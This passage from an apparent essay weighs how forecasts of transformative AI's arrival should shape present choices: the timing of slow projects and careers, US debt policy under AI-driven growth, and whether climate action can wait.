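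A reader of the Forethought essay disagreed with him about these specialists. The reader argued that a lot of research on problems other than alignment implicitly assumes long timelines, and that almost none of it explains how those problems would be solved if timelines are short. The reader's proposed solution was to pause AI development. Both criticisms can be right, since some of a field's work can rely too heavily on advanced AI arriving early while other work ignores that possibility.

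Ord's best example of slow work is a book, which he estimates takes about five years to have much effect, counting the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and for readers to take it up. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps about 80% of its expected value even if k is 0. He used to think there wasn't time to write another one. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a book would keep less than half of its expected value, because his median is 2030.

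Movements can grow for even longer. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined. This shows how much a slow project can achieve when there is time, but Ord has the benefit of knowing that transformative AI didn't arrive first. A project that needs 17 years is a much greater gamble now, because transformative AI might arrive before it is finished.

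Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines. This is consistent with his dates for advanced AI, which imply that a project taking ten years would keep more than half its value. Such a project would still be better than a quick alternative if it started out twice as good. He also says that AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which is a separate reason to do some of it immediately.

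Another difficulty with a late arrival is that the world will have changed. By 2035 the leading AI companies may be different, China may make its own advanced chips, and AI may have put many people out of work. Plans that depend on today's officials or companies could then fail even though there was plenty of time to finish them. Ord would therefore make long-term plans less specific to present circumstances and avoid public claims that will look foolish if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

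### Cotton-Barratt's case for risks that may come early

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) supports preparing for advanced AI to arrive early, even if that is unlikely. Few people can work on a problem that arises soon, whereas a later one will attract work for decades. If each extra hour achieves less than the one before, an hour spent on the early problem should do more good.

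He assumed that nobody knows how hard AI safety is to within a factor of about a thousand. Given that uncertainty, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success. Going from 10 years of research to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so an extra year is worth ten times as much after 10 years as after 100. If total effort is x, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of x, and the value of a little more effort is proportional to 1/x.

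Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with AI that arrives "later", in the five decades after that. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, supplied estimates for four ratios:

| Ratio | Range of estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of soon to chance of later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work to the soon problem, compared with the later one | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
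| Total work the later problem will receive, compared with the soon one | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Past work on the later problem, compared with the soon one | 1 to 10 | 3 |

His first model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do in future. It multiplies the first three medians:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

An extra hour on the soon problem is then about three times as valuable, although AI is much less likely to arrive soon. His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that anyone who increases the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher for good. Only the chance of each case and the amount of past work matter in this model:

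0.22 × 3 = 0.66

That makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt deliberately chose two extremes and thought the truth lay between them. He concluded only that the two kinds of work are roughly equally valuable and that the sooner problem probably deserved more attention than it was getting. He thought people working on the later problem should mostly try to bring others into the field. This qualifies Ord's 2014 advice to leave most research on specific risks until later.

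The numbers are very uncertain. The first model gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest estimates and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt warned that using a different person's estimates, or a different assumption about how quickly returns diminish, could reverse the conclusion.

The probabilities have also changed a lot since 2015. His "soon" period ends in 2035, and Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 63% chance of arrival before 2033, which makes the first ratio at least 1.7. With the other medians unchanged, both models would favour the soon problem, by factors of about 25 and 5. I would not trust these factors, because many more people now work on AI safety and those medians have surely changed too. But the original objection that early arrival was too unlikely to plan for is now much weaker. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later and more detailed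 model, also concluded that funders should probably spend more now.

### Leverage in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Many people who work on AI risk believe their work has the most leverage if advanced AI arrives early. One reader made this case in a reply to Ord, arguing that early arrival is more neglected and more dangerous, and that people can target their work better when the world still looks like today's. The reader also expected work aimed at an early date to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at a late date would be if AI came early.

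MacAskill and Taylor (2026) reply in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* that this leaves out part of the calculation. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, so they multiply how much someone can reduce the risk of takeover by the value of the future without one. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing a coup, they multiply the improvement by the chance that no AI takeover happens.

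MacAskill and Taylor consider three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. To compare the value of the future in each case, they assume that nearly all of it comes from the chance of an outcome close to the best possible. Reaching such an outcome requires people to avoid several failures, so MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of avoiding each failure and multiplied the results. Every figure in the table assumes that AI doesn't take over and that people have avoided the failures in the rows above.

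| Chance of success | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't gain control of almost everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can cooperate with others | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
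| Value of the future, as they report it | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both find that the future is most valuable if the date is 2035. On Taylor's figures, it is 29% more valuable than with 2027 and 93% more than with 2045. On MacAskill's, it is 54% and 58% more valuable. Taylor's 93% seems to contain a mistake, because her four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this lowers the 93% to about 75% and doesn't change the order of the three dates.

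The low value for 2027 comes mainly from the risk that a few people seize power during a very fast intelligence explosion. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in the US, if the US dominates, at 22% in 2027 and 7% in 2045. The low value for 2045 comes mainly from assumptions about China. She gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage (a lead big enough to dominate everyone else) in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. If China gets one, she thinks there is about a 50% chance that a tiny group ends up in control. MacAskill also uses 50% for China, and 10% to 20% for the US.

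The results depend heavily on these assumptions. If a Chinese lead were no more likely than an American one to end in extreme concentration of power, Taylor's estimate of the chance of avoiding it in 2045 would rise from 75% to about 94%. Assumptions about China also affect the estimates of whose values will shape the future, and whether those values will be "good enough" is even harder to forecast than who will make the best chips. A reader who expects American institutions to weaken over the next twenty years, or Chinese ones to open up, could reasonably get a different ranking.

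MacAskill and Taylor estimate that a researcher who could reduce the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should concentrate on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. They think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a couple of years. With more time, funders could build organisations and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI researchers. For work that aims to improve the future in other ways, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour concentrating on dates around 2045, because they think AI takeover is less likely if AI comes later.

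The leverage for each date still has to be multiplied by the probability of that date. On Taylor's figures, someone who could reduce the risk by 1.5 points in the 2027 case and one point in the 2035 case would have slightly more leverage in 2027. But if they thought the 2035 case was twice as likely, they should still concentrate on it.

MacAskill and Taylor call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Taylor describes several of her numbers as guesses that she can't fully explain. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They consider the estimates less important than the general point that people should ask how good the future will be if they succeed, as well as how much they can reduce the risk.

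### Whether a degree is worth the delay

Levin (2026), who works at Coefficient Giving, shows in *Timelines to what?* how leverage can change an ordinary career choice. In the example, someone could take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective through 2036, after which the benefit would disappear. If transformative AI came at the end of 2033, both options would be equally valuable, because five years of work at 1.4 times the usual effectiveness equal the seven years of work possible without the degree.

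Levin then asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since many will come before or after any technical milestone. He uses rough numbers from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The last 40% is the same with or without the degree, so only the years up to 2036 affect the comparison. Over those years, someone who starts work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. Someone who takes the degree misses the first period but scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so taking the degree is slightly better.

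The answer changes when Levin accounts for leverage. He gives work before 2029 three times as much weight, because fewer people are doing it and they can see better what is needed, and work after 2036 a third as much. After rescaling, the period before 2029 has 44% of the total weight. Starting work now scores 87 by the end of 2036, compared with about 60 with the degree.

Levin took his multipliers from an internal survey that had asked a slightly different question, and says they may be "totally wrong". But the degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years, since 1.2 × 15 + 45 = 63. The case against the degree therefore holds even if the difference is small rather than threefold, unless the degree adds much more than 40%.

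### Actions that are good on any timeline

People may be able to make many choices without this arithmetic. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argued that most of the actions people need to take are the same for any reasonable range of dates. He listed better risk assessment for AI systems, coordination between developers, competent people in companies and governments, the beginnings of serious regulation, and basic research on safety and policy. He accepted that it would matter whether AGI was one year or a hundred years away.

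An action can be good on any timeline because its benefits come soon (S is close to 1) or because most of its value remains after advanced AI arrives (k is close to 1). A company that learns to assess the risks of its current AI gains something this year, and its staff will know more when they have to assess the next system. Brundage thought much of his list had both kinds of benefit.

He also drew on his experience between 2020 and 2022, when he and his colleagues correctly expected AI to get much better at producing language and images. They were confident in this forecast, but it didn't help them prepare very much. They still had to examine each system when it appeared, discover risks that they couldn't have foreseen, and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts. This is one person's account of a few years, but it suggests that we shouldn't spend a great deal of effort on moving a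 median forecast by a year or two.

Several readers gave examples where the date does matter. One said that an expensive project may be worth twice as much if AGI is twice as likely within ten years, which could decide whether anyone should fund it. Examples included computing power for a favoured AI company and protective equipment against pandemics. Brundage agreed that spending on computing power could be more sensitive to timelines than the policies on his list. Another reader said that, as a technical safety researcher, they would develop the best existing methods if AGI were five years away, look for new ideas if it were ten, and train other people if it were twenty. This reader thought the difference between five and ten years mattered much more than the difference between twenty and twenty-five.

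Brundage's argument is therefore more useful for deciding whether to act than for deciding how much to spend or which research to do. MacAskill and Taylor similarly note that people who prepare for early arrival also build a research community that can turn to other problems if AI comes late. But they warn that some preparation for late arrival has to start now. For example, it might take many years to develop a strong AI safety community in China, and that community would be most useful if China were leading when advanced AI arrived.

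### Evidence that would change the ranking

Suppose a slow project would do three times as much good as a quick one, but only in early 2037. On Kokotajlo's forecast, it comes out ahead if k is above about 0.12:

3 × (0.24 + 0.76 × 0.12) ≈ 1

If the slow project were only twice as good, k would have to be above 0.34. On Ord's forecast, the project that is three times as good would be the better choice even with k at 0. A funder who is confident that half the benefit would survive can choose the slow project in either case without deciding when advanced AI is likely to arrive. When k is close to zero, new evidence about the speed of AI progress could reverse the choice.

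Some of that evidence will come from the passing of time. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by January 2029 and nothing else changes Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance that it still won't have arrived by early 2037 rises from 24% to 33%. If it hasn't arrived by January 2033, the chance rises to 65%. Slow projects would then look much better, but anyone who had waited to start them would have lost those years.

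Evidence about k is often easier to find, because people can look for it in their own field. A medical charity can check whether AI has shortened clinical trials or only the search for drugs. Alignment researchers could give an AI several unfinished research programmes and see whether it makes more progress with them than it does without them. If it doesn't, the argument for starting research that only AI will finish becomes much weaker.

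Leverage is the hardest part to measure. For Cotton-Barratt's model, it would help to know how much work people are likely to put into preparing for early arrival and for late arrival. MacAskill and Taylor's ranking could change if Chinese companies took the lead sooner than expected, or if funders found ways to spend large sums well at short notice. Brundage said he would take timelines more seriously if he saw several historical cases in which forecasts led people to make sensible changes to their plans that the evidence already available would not have justified.

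## Whether faster growth would take care of public debt

When a government raises taxes or cuts spending now to repair its budget, most of the benefit comes decades later. If advanced AI would make the economy grow fast enough to shrink the debt anyway, very little of that benefit would remain after the AI arrived, so k in the formula for later benefits would be close to zero. Two of the best-known people in the AI industry have made a similar argument.

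### What Musk and Amodei claim

In November 2025, Elon Musk told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that AI and robotics were "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis" (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the country was certain to go bankrupt without AI and robots, which he expected to produce double-digit growth within years. Patel asked why, in that case, he had bothered to cut spending at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. Musk answered that he had hoped to delay bankruptcy long enough to build the AI and robots.

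In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described one possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10% a year and the budget is balanced, but 20% of people don't have jobs. The budget analyst Riedl (2026) quotes him in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget* as saying that the budget "may balance without us doing anything because there's so much growth".

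Faster growth from AI may already be part of official plans. According to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), the Trump administration projects real growth of 3% a year, compared with the 2% others assume, and AI appears to be a significant reason. With this growth, higher tariffs and lower interest rates, the administration expects the deficit to halve over ten years instead of doubling.

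Musk and Amodei are making slightly different claims. A balanced budget means that the government stops borrowing, but it can keep its debt under control without doing so, because debt can shrink relative to the economy even if the government runs a deficit every year. Fortune (2026) puts the US debt at $39.5 trillion, which includes money that parts of the government owe each other. The figures below use only debt held by the public, which Economic Innovation Group puts at about $31 trillion, or roughly 100% of GDP (the economy's annual output).

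### How growth and interest change the debt ratio

Economists usually measure debt as a share of GDP, because a larger economy can support more of it. Three things change this ratio: the interest rate r that the government pays, the growth rate g of the economy, and the primary deficit p, which is the amount by which spending exceeds revenue before counting interest. If debt starts the year at a share d of GDP, then by the end of the year:

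change in the debt ratio = p + d × (r − g) / (1 + g)

Interest adds to the debt, while growth makes the existing debt smaller relative to the economy. The interest and growth rates must either both include inflation or both exclude it. Suppose debt is 100% of GDP and the primary deficit is 3%, which is close to the current US position.

| Growth | Interest rate | Annual change in the debt ratio |
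|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.5% | +2.5 points |
| 6% | 3.5% | +0.6 points |
| 6% | 5.5% | +2.5 points |

Two extra percentage points of growth almost stop the debt ratio from rising, but the benefit disappears if the interest rate also rises by two points. Growth can therefore rescue the budget only by outpacing interest rates or by reducing the primary deficit, which requires revenue to grow faster than spending.

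The last row of the table overstates the debt ratio in the first few years, because it applies the new interest rate to all debt at once. Governments borrow for fixed periods and pay the old rate until each bond matures. If a fifth of the debt matures each year, the ratio reaches about 109% after five years of 6% growth, compared with 113% if all of it reprices immediately. A surprise boom therefore helps for a while, especially when a government has borrowed for long periods.

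### Why expecting advanced AI can raise interest rates

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that interest rates may rise before the extra growth comes. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone by then also have less reason to save. Lenders will want a higher return in both cases, so people who disagree completely about alignment should agree that real interest rates (adjusted for inflation) will rise once investors take transformative AI seriously.

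A standard formula for the real interest rate shows the size of the effect:

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption, δ is the annual risk of extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as someone gets richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 6% gives 7%. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 4% chance of extinction each year, the rate is also 7%.

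This weakens the case that growth would shrink existing debt. Each extra percentage point of growth raises the interest rate by one point if γ is 1, which leaves the gap between them unchanged, and by two points if γ is 2. The formula is only a rough guide, because the people who lend to governments may not be the ones whose incomes grow. If most of the gains go to rich people who save a large part of their income, rates could rise by less. Foreign investment in a booming America might also hold rates down, while spending on data centres and power plants would push them up.

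The timing could be worse than the table shows, because expecting a boom could raise interest rates before growth picks up. Suppose investors become convinced, correctly, that transformative AI is five years away, and the rate on new government debt jumps from 3.5% to 6.5% while growth is still 4%. If a fifth of the debt matures each year, debt climbs from 100% to 122% of GDP in five years, instead of 112% without the jump. Annual interest payments reach about 7% of GDP, nearly twice what they would have been.

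In mid-2026, PBS reported that US borrowing costs were at their highest since 2007, but this is weak evidence that investors expect transformative AI. The country was three months into a war with Iran, federal borrowing was already very high, and rates were at least as high in 2007, when hardly any investor was thinking about superintelligence. Yields on long-term inflation-protected bonds would be more informative because they exclude expected inflation, but they could still rise because of government borrowing or ordinary investment in data centres.

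Anyone who expects advanced AI by 2030 therefore has to believe either that most investors are wrong or that something else is keeping interest rates down. Investors may well be wrong, since few of them have studied the subject. But if they change their minds, the government will have to pay higher interest on new debt almost immediately, while the extra tax revenue from faster growth may be years away.

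### What a productivity boom does to the US budget

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects US federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056 under current law. Its projections already assume a small benefit from AI over the next decade. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) tests the effect of larger benefits by varying the growth of total factor productivity in CBO's projections. Total factor productivity measures how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and capital, and CBO expects it to grow by 1.1% a year on average.

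| Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Debt in 2056, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 175% |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to their income | 136% |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth of people | 126% |
| 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |
| 1 point | Workers and owners of capital in the richest fifth | 81% |

An extra half point of growth a year would make GDP 16% larger after three decades, but debt would still rise from its present level in every case except the last.

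In the case where everyone gains, debt is 39 points lower than in CBO's projection. Of those points, 30 come from government spending that fails to keep up with the economy. For example, Social Security pensions rise with prices once someone has retired, so retired people would fall further behind workers as wages grew faster. Another 7 points come from the combined effect of growth and interest rates on existing debt, and only 2 come from higher revenue as a share of GDP.

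Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let spending fall this far relative to GDP. Most spending outside the largest benefit programmes has shown no long-term trend relative to GDP, because politicians have repeatedly raised it as the country became richer. If they prevented the whole fall, faster growth would reduce debt by only about 9 points of GDP instead of 39, and debt would still reach roughly 166% of GDP. Growth alone therefore contributes little, and most of the reduction depends on voters accepting a government that shrinks relative to the economy.

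CBO assumes that the interest rate rises by about as much as productivity growth does. If the rate didn't rise at all, debt would be another 12 points lower after thirty years.

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, find that a once-in-a-generation increase in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036. With debt at 100% of GDP and growth of 5% including inflation, any deficit below about 4.8% of GDP lowers the debt ratio. But they also model five side effects of AI: longer lives, fewer people in work, a shift from wages to profits, higher interest rates and an arms race. Together these could cancel out more than half of the gain. The deficit would then be above 4%, and the debt ratio might hardly fall.

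Riedl assumes that AI adds one percentage point a year to growth in output per hour, much as computers and the internet did from 1995 to 2005. She estimates the effects on the budget in 2036:

| Item | Annual effect in 2036 |
|---|---|
| Extra tax revenue and savings on government staff, on optimistic assumptions | A little over $1 trillion |
| Support for displaced workers and the taxes they no longer pay | −$250 billion |
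| Higher interest rates on government debt | −$240 billion |
| Net gain, after adding the interest saved by borrowing less | About $600 billion |

This would remove a little over an eighth of the $4.4 trillion deficit that Riedl expects. Her baseline is more pessimistic than CBO's because she assumes that current policies continue, even where the law says they will end. Balancing the budget is also a stricter test than necessary, but her conclusion holds even if the goal is only to keep debt from rising as a share of GDP. Her figures imply debt of around 130% of GDP in 2036. With growth of 5%, a deficit of about 6% of GDP would hold that ratio steady, but the deficit would still be about 8% after the gains from AI.

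Riedl may have underestimated the interest cost. She assumes that AI raises interest rates by 0.4 percentage points, near the middle of the estimates she cites. If rates rose by a full point, in line with CBO's assumption, the cost would be about $600 billion instead of $240 billion, and the net gain would fall to roughly $240 billion.

Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that debt levels off as a share of the economy in the best scenario published in May by the Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre. This scenario requires strong productivity growth without mass unemployment. In a second report from the Lab, published in July, Iselin and Nunn (2026), *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid growth from AI would bring in up to $216 billion of extra federal revenue by 2030 under the present tax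 system, or about 0.7% of the existing debt. The Lab's work therefore supports the claim that a boom would help, but not that it would remove the need to deal with the debt.

Politicians can also undo the gains quickly. Researchers at Brookings, a think tank, report that projected debt for 2055 rose from 156% to about 172% of GDP in one year, largely because of policy changes. That increase is about two-fifths of the reduction in debt that Dynan and colleagues expect from thirty years of extra productivity growth.

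### Whether the government can tax the gains

How much faster growth reduces public debt depends on how the extra income is taxed. Doubling the increase in productivity growth makes no difference to debt in 2056 in the cases where all the gains shift from wages to capital. Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of only 15% on the extra capital income from AI, whereas CBO estimates that the richest fifth of households paid an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax in 2022.

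The 15% tax rate is based on an average across two kinds of income. Income from new investment in equipment and buildings is taxed at about 10%, because of generous tax rules. Profits well above the normal return, and returns on existing assets, are taxed at about 28%, counting taxes on both companies and shareholders. If each kind makes up half of the total, the average is 19%, and subtracting four points for tax evasion gives 15%. These are rough assumptions, but the tax rate would have to be much higher than 15% to remove the effect.

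ITIF, a think tank that studies technology policy, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) that the tax base would erode only if workers' share of income fell dramatically and for many years. It considers this very unlikely because people who lose jobs to AI will probably find others. Earlier machines did create work as well as destroy it, but they couldn't do most of the new jobs. If AI can learn a new job as soon as a company creates it, and do it for less, we can infer little from past experience.

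The government could respond by taxing profits and capital gains more heavily, taxing consumption, or buying shares in companies so that the public receives part of their profits. Dynan and colleagues warn that if AI makes owners of capital much richer, they may gain enough influence to block such changes. That is a reason to make these changes before the gains arrive, even if nobody yet knows whether they will be needed.

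### Displaced workers and longer lives

If a boom puts people out of work, the government loses their taxes and has to support them. Riedl estimates that this would offset between 15% and 40% of the new revenue. She thinks the more likely problem is a shortage of junior jobs, which could leave four or five million young people in worse work or none. In the Budget Lab's May scenarios, large job losses and government help for workers also reduce the improvement in the debt. Some of the benefit could remain after the government has paid for reasonable help, so Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*, goes too far in summing this up as a rescue that works only if Washington abandons displaced workers.

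The cost depends heavily on who gets the help. Suppose that Amodei's 20% means a fifth of the labour force, or about 34 million Americans, and the government pays each of them $15,000 a year. That would cost $510 billion a year, less than 2% of today's GDP. If the economy grew by 10% a year, a few months of growth would cover it, provided the government could tax the proceeds. But Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying $15,000 to everyone would cost over $5 trillion a year, almost as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. Riedl finds that even a universal payment of $3,000 would use up all the new revenue in her estimate.

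Longer lives would be one of AI's greatest benefits, but they would also increase the cost of pensions and healthcare. If people who would have drawn a pension for 20 years draw it for 22, each pension costs 10% more. Governments could offset this by raising the retirement age, and healthier people might be glad to work longer. But a higher retirement age won't help if AI has already taken the jobs. Dynan and colleagues suggest that governments might then want people to retire earlier, to leave work for others.

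AI might also make healthcare cheaper. Administration accounts for about a quarter of American health spending, and AI could do much of that work. But Riedl points out that hospitals and insurers have often kept the savings from earlier improvements. New treatments that people want could also raise spending.

### Growth far beyond the models

All these forecasts concern productivity booms, most of which resemble the arrival of computers more than a Singularity. They show that an extra half point or point of growth probably won't fix the budget, but they can't be used to refute someone who expects growth of 10% or 20% a year. Riedl calculates that growth in output per hour would have to rise permanently from 1.5% to about 5.5% a year to balance the budget, before counting the extra costs of interest and unemployment. Amodei's 10% is far above that rate.

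In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?*, one speaker gives good reasons to doubt Amodei's expectation of 5% to 10% growth, citing the effects of earlier technological revolutions and a shrinking American labour force. But earlier revolutions didn't produce machines that could replace researchers, so these reasons can't rule out a much faster revolution this time.

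Suppose growth reaches 20% a year for a decade, starting with debt at 100% of GDP and a primary deficit of 3%. If the government pays 5% interest, the debt ratio falls to about 44%. If interest rates also rise to 20%, it climbs to 130%. So even explosive growth reduces the ratio only if it outpaces interest or the government collects enough extra revenue to stop running a primary deficit.

Falling prices could also limit how much faster growth reduces the debt burden. Musk warned in the Kamath interview that AI and robots might lead to deflation. If real output grows by 10% in a year but prices fall by 5%, GDP in dollars rises by only 4.5%. The debt is fixed in dollars, so it would shrink relative to GDP no faster than it does with ordinary growth and inflation. A central bank could probably prevent the deflation by creating more money, but it would have to act quickly.

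The most serious reason to doubt that a Singularity would take care of public debt is that the new income might go to companies that pay little tax. In an essay on taxation published by Brookings, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood imagine companies run entirely by AI systems, which reinvest nearly everything they earn in data centres and power plants. These companies would report little taxable profit, employ hardly anyone and sell little to human consumers. The economy could grow very quickly while tax revenue barely changed.

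The ratio of debt to GDP would be misleading if AI companies produced much of the growth but paid little tax. A country with GDP of 100, debt of 100 and tax revenue of 17 owes nearly six years of revenue. If AI companies then add another 100 to GDP but pay only 2 in tax, debt falls from 100% to 50% of GDP, but the government still owes more than five years of revenue. To benefit from the growth, it would have to find a way to tax those companies more or own part of them.

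If it can do that, Musk and Amodei have a strong case. A country ten times richer could pay off today's debt with a modest tax on its new wealth. Their claim is weakest for the years before this happens, and for a boom that puts millions of people out of work but is too small to pay for everything.

### Needless austerity or a debt crisis

If a government cuts spending to reduce its debt and AI then makes the country rich, people will have gone without services so that much richer taxpayers could later pay less interest. Some of them would have lost medical care or schooling that they could never get back. The same objection applies to neglecting any present harm.

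If a government waits for AI to speed up growth and that doesn't happen, the cost of the delay depends on interest rates. Suppose growth is 4%, interest is 5% and the primary deficit stays at 3% of GDP. Stabilizing debt at today's level of 100% of GDP would require tax rises or spending cuts worth about 4.0% of GDP. After ten years of waiting, debt would be about 141% of GDP, and stabilizing it would require about 4.4%. That increase is surprisingly small, but it assumes that lenders don't demand higher interest rates.

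If the US relies on AI to produce enough growth to manage its debt and that growth doesn't come, Riedl expects a debt crisis, followed by brutal tax increases and benefit cuts. The US borrows in its own currency, so it can always create dollars to pay its lenders, but this could cause high inflation. A default or a burst of inflation could ruin savers and cause a deep recession, though it wouldn't destroy any factories, since debt, as Staniford observed, isn't a physical quantity. A crisis during the transition to advanced AI would be particularly harmful, because the government might be unable to borrow just when millions of workers needed help.

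Suppose, as a rough illustration, that growth from AI has a 70% chance of rescuing the budget in time, and that if it doesn't, waiting has a 20% chance of causing a crisis. Waiting then has a 6% chance of ending in a crisis (0.3 × 0.2), while austerity has a 70% chance of proving needless. Austerity is worth it only if a crisis would do at least about twelve times as much harm as needless austerity. If the chance of rescue is only 20%, the chance of a crisis rises to 16%, and austerity is worth it even if a crisis would do only slightly more harm than needless austerity.

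Someone who expects advanced AI very soon can therefore reasonably oppose harsh cuts now. But even Kokotajlo's forecast leaves a 24% chance that it won't have arrived by early 2037, and its arrival would resolve the debt only if growth were fast, interest rates stayed manageable and the gains were taxed. A person can be 70% confident that AI will arrive early and much less confident that all of these things will happen.

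Some measures are worth taking under either view because they cost little even if AI does fix the budget. A treasury could borrow for longer periods, so that a jump in interest rates takes years to affect most of its debt. It would normally pay a slightly higher rate, but it would be protected if investors suddenly started to expect transformative AI. Congress could also close tax loopholes for capital income before the people who benefit from them become more powerful.

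Dynan and colleagues suggest laws with automatic triggers. For example, help for displaced workers could begin if unemployment stayed above a certain level, or the government could start buying shares if owners of capital received more than a certain share of national income. A deficit law could work the same way: it might schedule tax rises for 2032 and cancel them if debt had already begun to fall. Lenders would see a credible plan, and taxpayers wouldn't pay for a problem that growth had solved. The main weakness is that a later Congress could repeal the law when the tax rises came due.

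### Evidence that would settle the question

Faster growth alone wouldn't show that Musk and Amodei are right, because it has to reach the budget. Several figures that governments already publish would show whether it does:

| What to watch | Evidence for a rescue | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | Several years at 5% or more | A rise of about one point, as in the late 1990s |
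| Real interest rates compared with growth | Growth rises more than rates do | Rates rise first, or by as much |
| Tax revenue as a share of GDP | It rises as AI companies grow | It falls as income moves from wages to lightly taxed profits |
| Spending other than interest, as a share of GDP | It falls and voters accept this | Congress raises it to keep up with the economy, or to support displaced workers |

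The primary deficit is the best single figure to follow because it reflects both revenue and spending. If growth in output per hour stays above 3% for several years and the primary deficit is still about 3% of GDP, then either the government can't or won't tax the gains, or Congress is spending them. More growth of the same kind would then be a poor reason to delay new taxes or spending cuts. If the primary deficit disappears without such measures while interest rates stay below the growth rate, the debt ratio will fall by itself, and Amodei will have been nearly right.

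## Whether climate action can wait for advanced AI

Growth can shrink an old debt relative to the economy, but it doesn't reduce the warming caused by carbon dioxide already emitted. For climate action to wait until advanced AI arrives, the AI would therefore have to help people stop emitting much faster, remove carbon dioxide from the air cheaply, or protect themselves from the warming.

### The case for waiting

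Economists expect most of the damage from climate change to come late in this century. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) builds on DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. In DICE, 3°C of warming costs the world about 3.1% of its output each year. The loss rises with the square of the warming, so 1.5°C, close to today's level, costs about 0.8%.

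If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the annual loss from climate change will still be small. AI could then find cheaper batteries, reactors and ways to capture carbon dioxide, and robots could build them, as Drum imagined. On this view, expensive emission cuts today make people pay to protect a later population that will be richer and have better technology.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made a well-known version of this argument on 1 October 2024. According to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*, he spoke at an energy summit held by a think tank that he funds. An interviewer asked whether the world could meet both AI's energy demand and its climate goals. ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway* reports his answer that the world will miss the goals regardless, because people are not organised to meet them. He accepted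 that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies and asks whether AI is valuable enough to justify the bet. Schmidt's financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. A better objection is that further emissions do harm even if the world is going to miss a climate target, since missing it by 0.2°C is much better than missing it by 0.5°C. The people who would suffer from the extra warming also never agreed to the bet. AlgorithmWatch raised the same objection about water and data centres.

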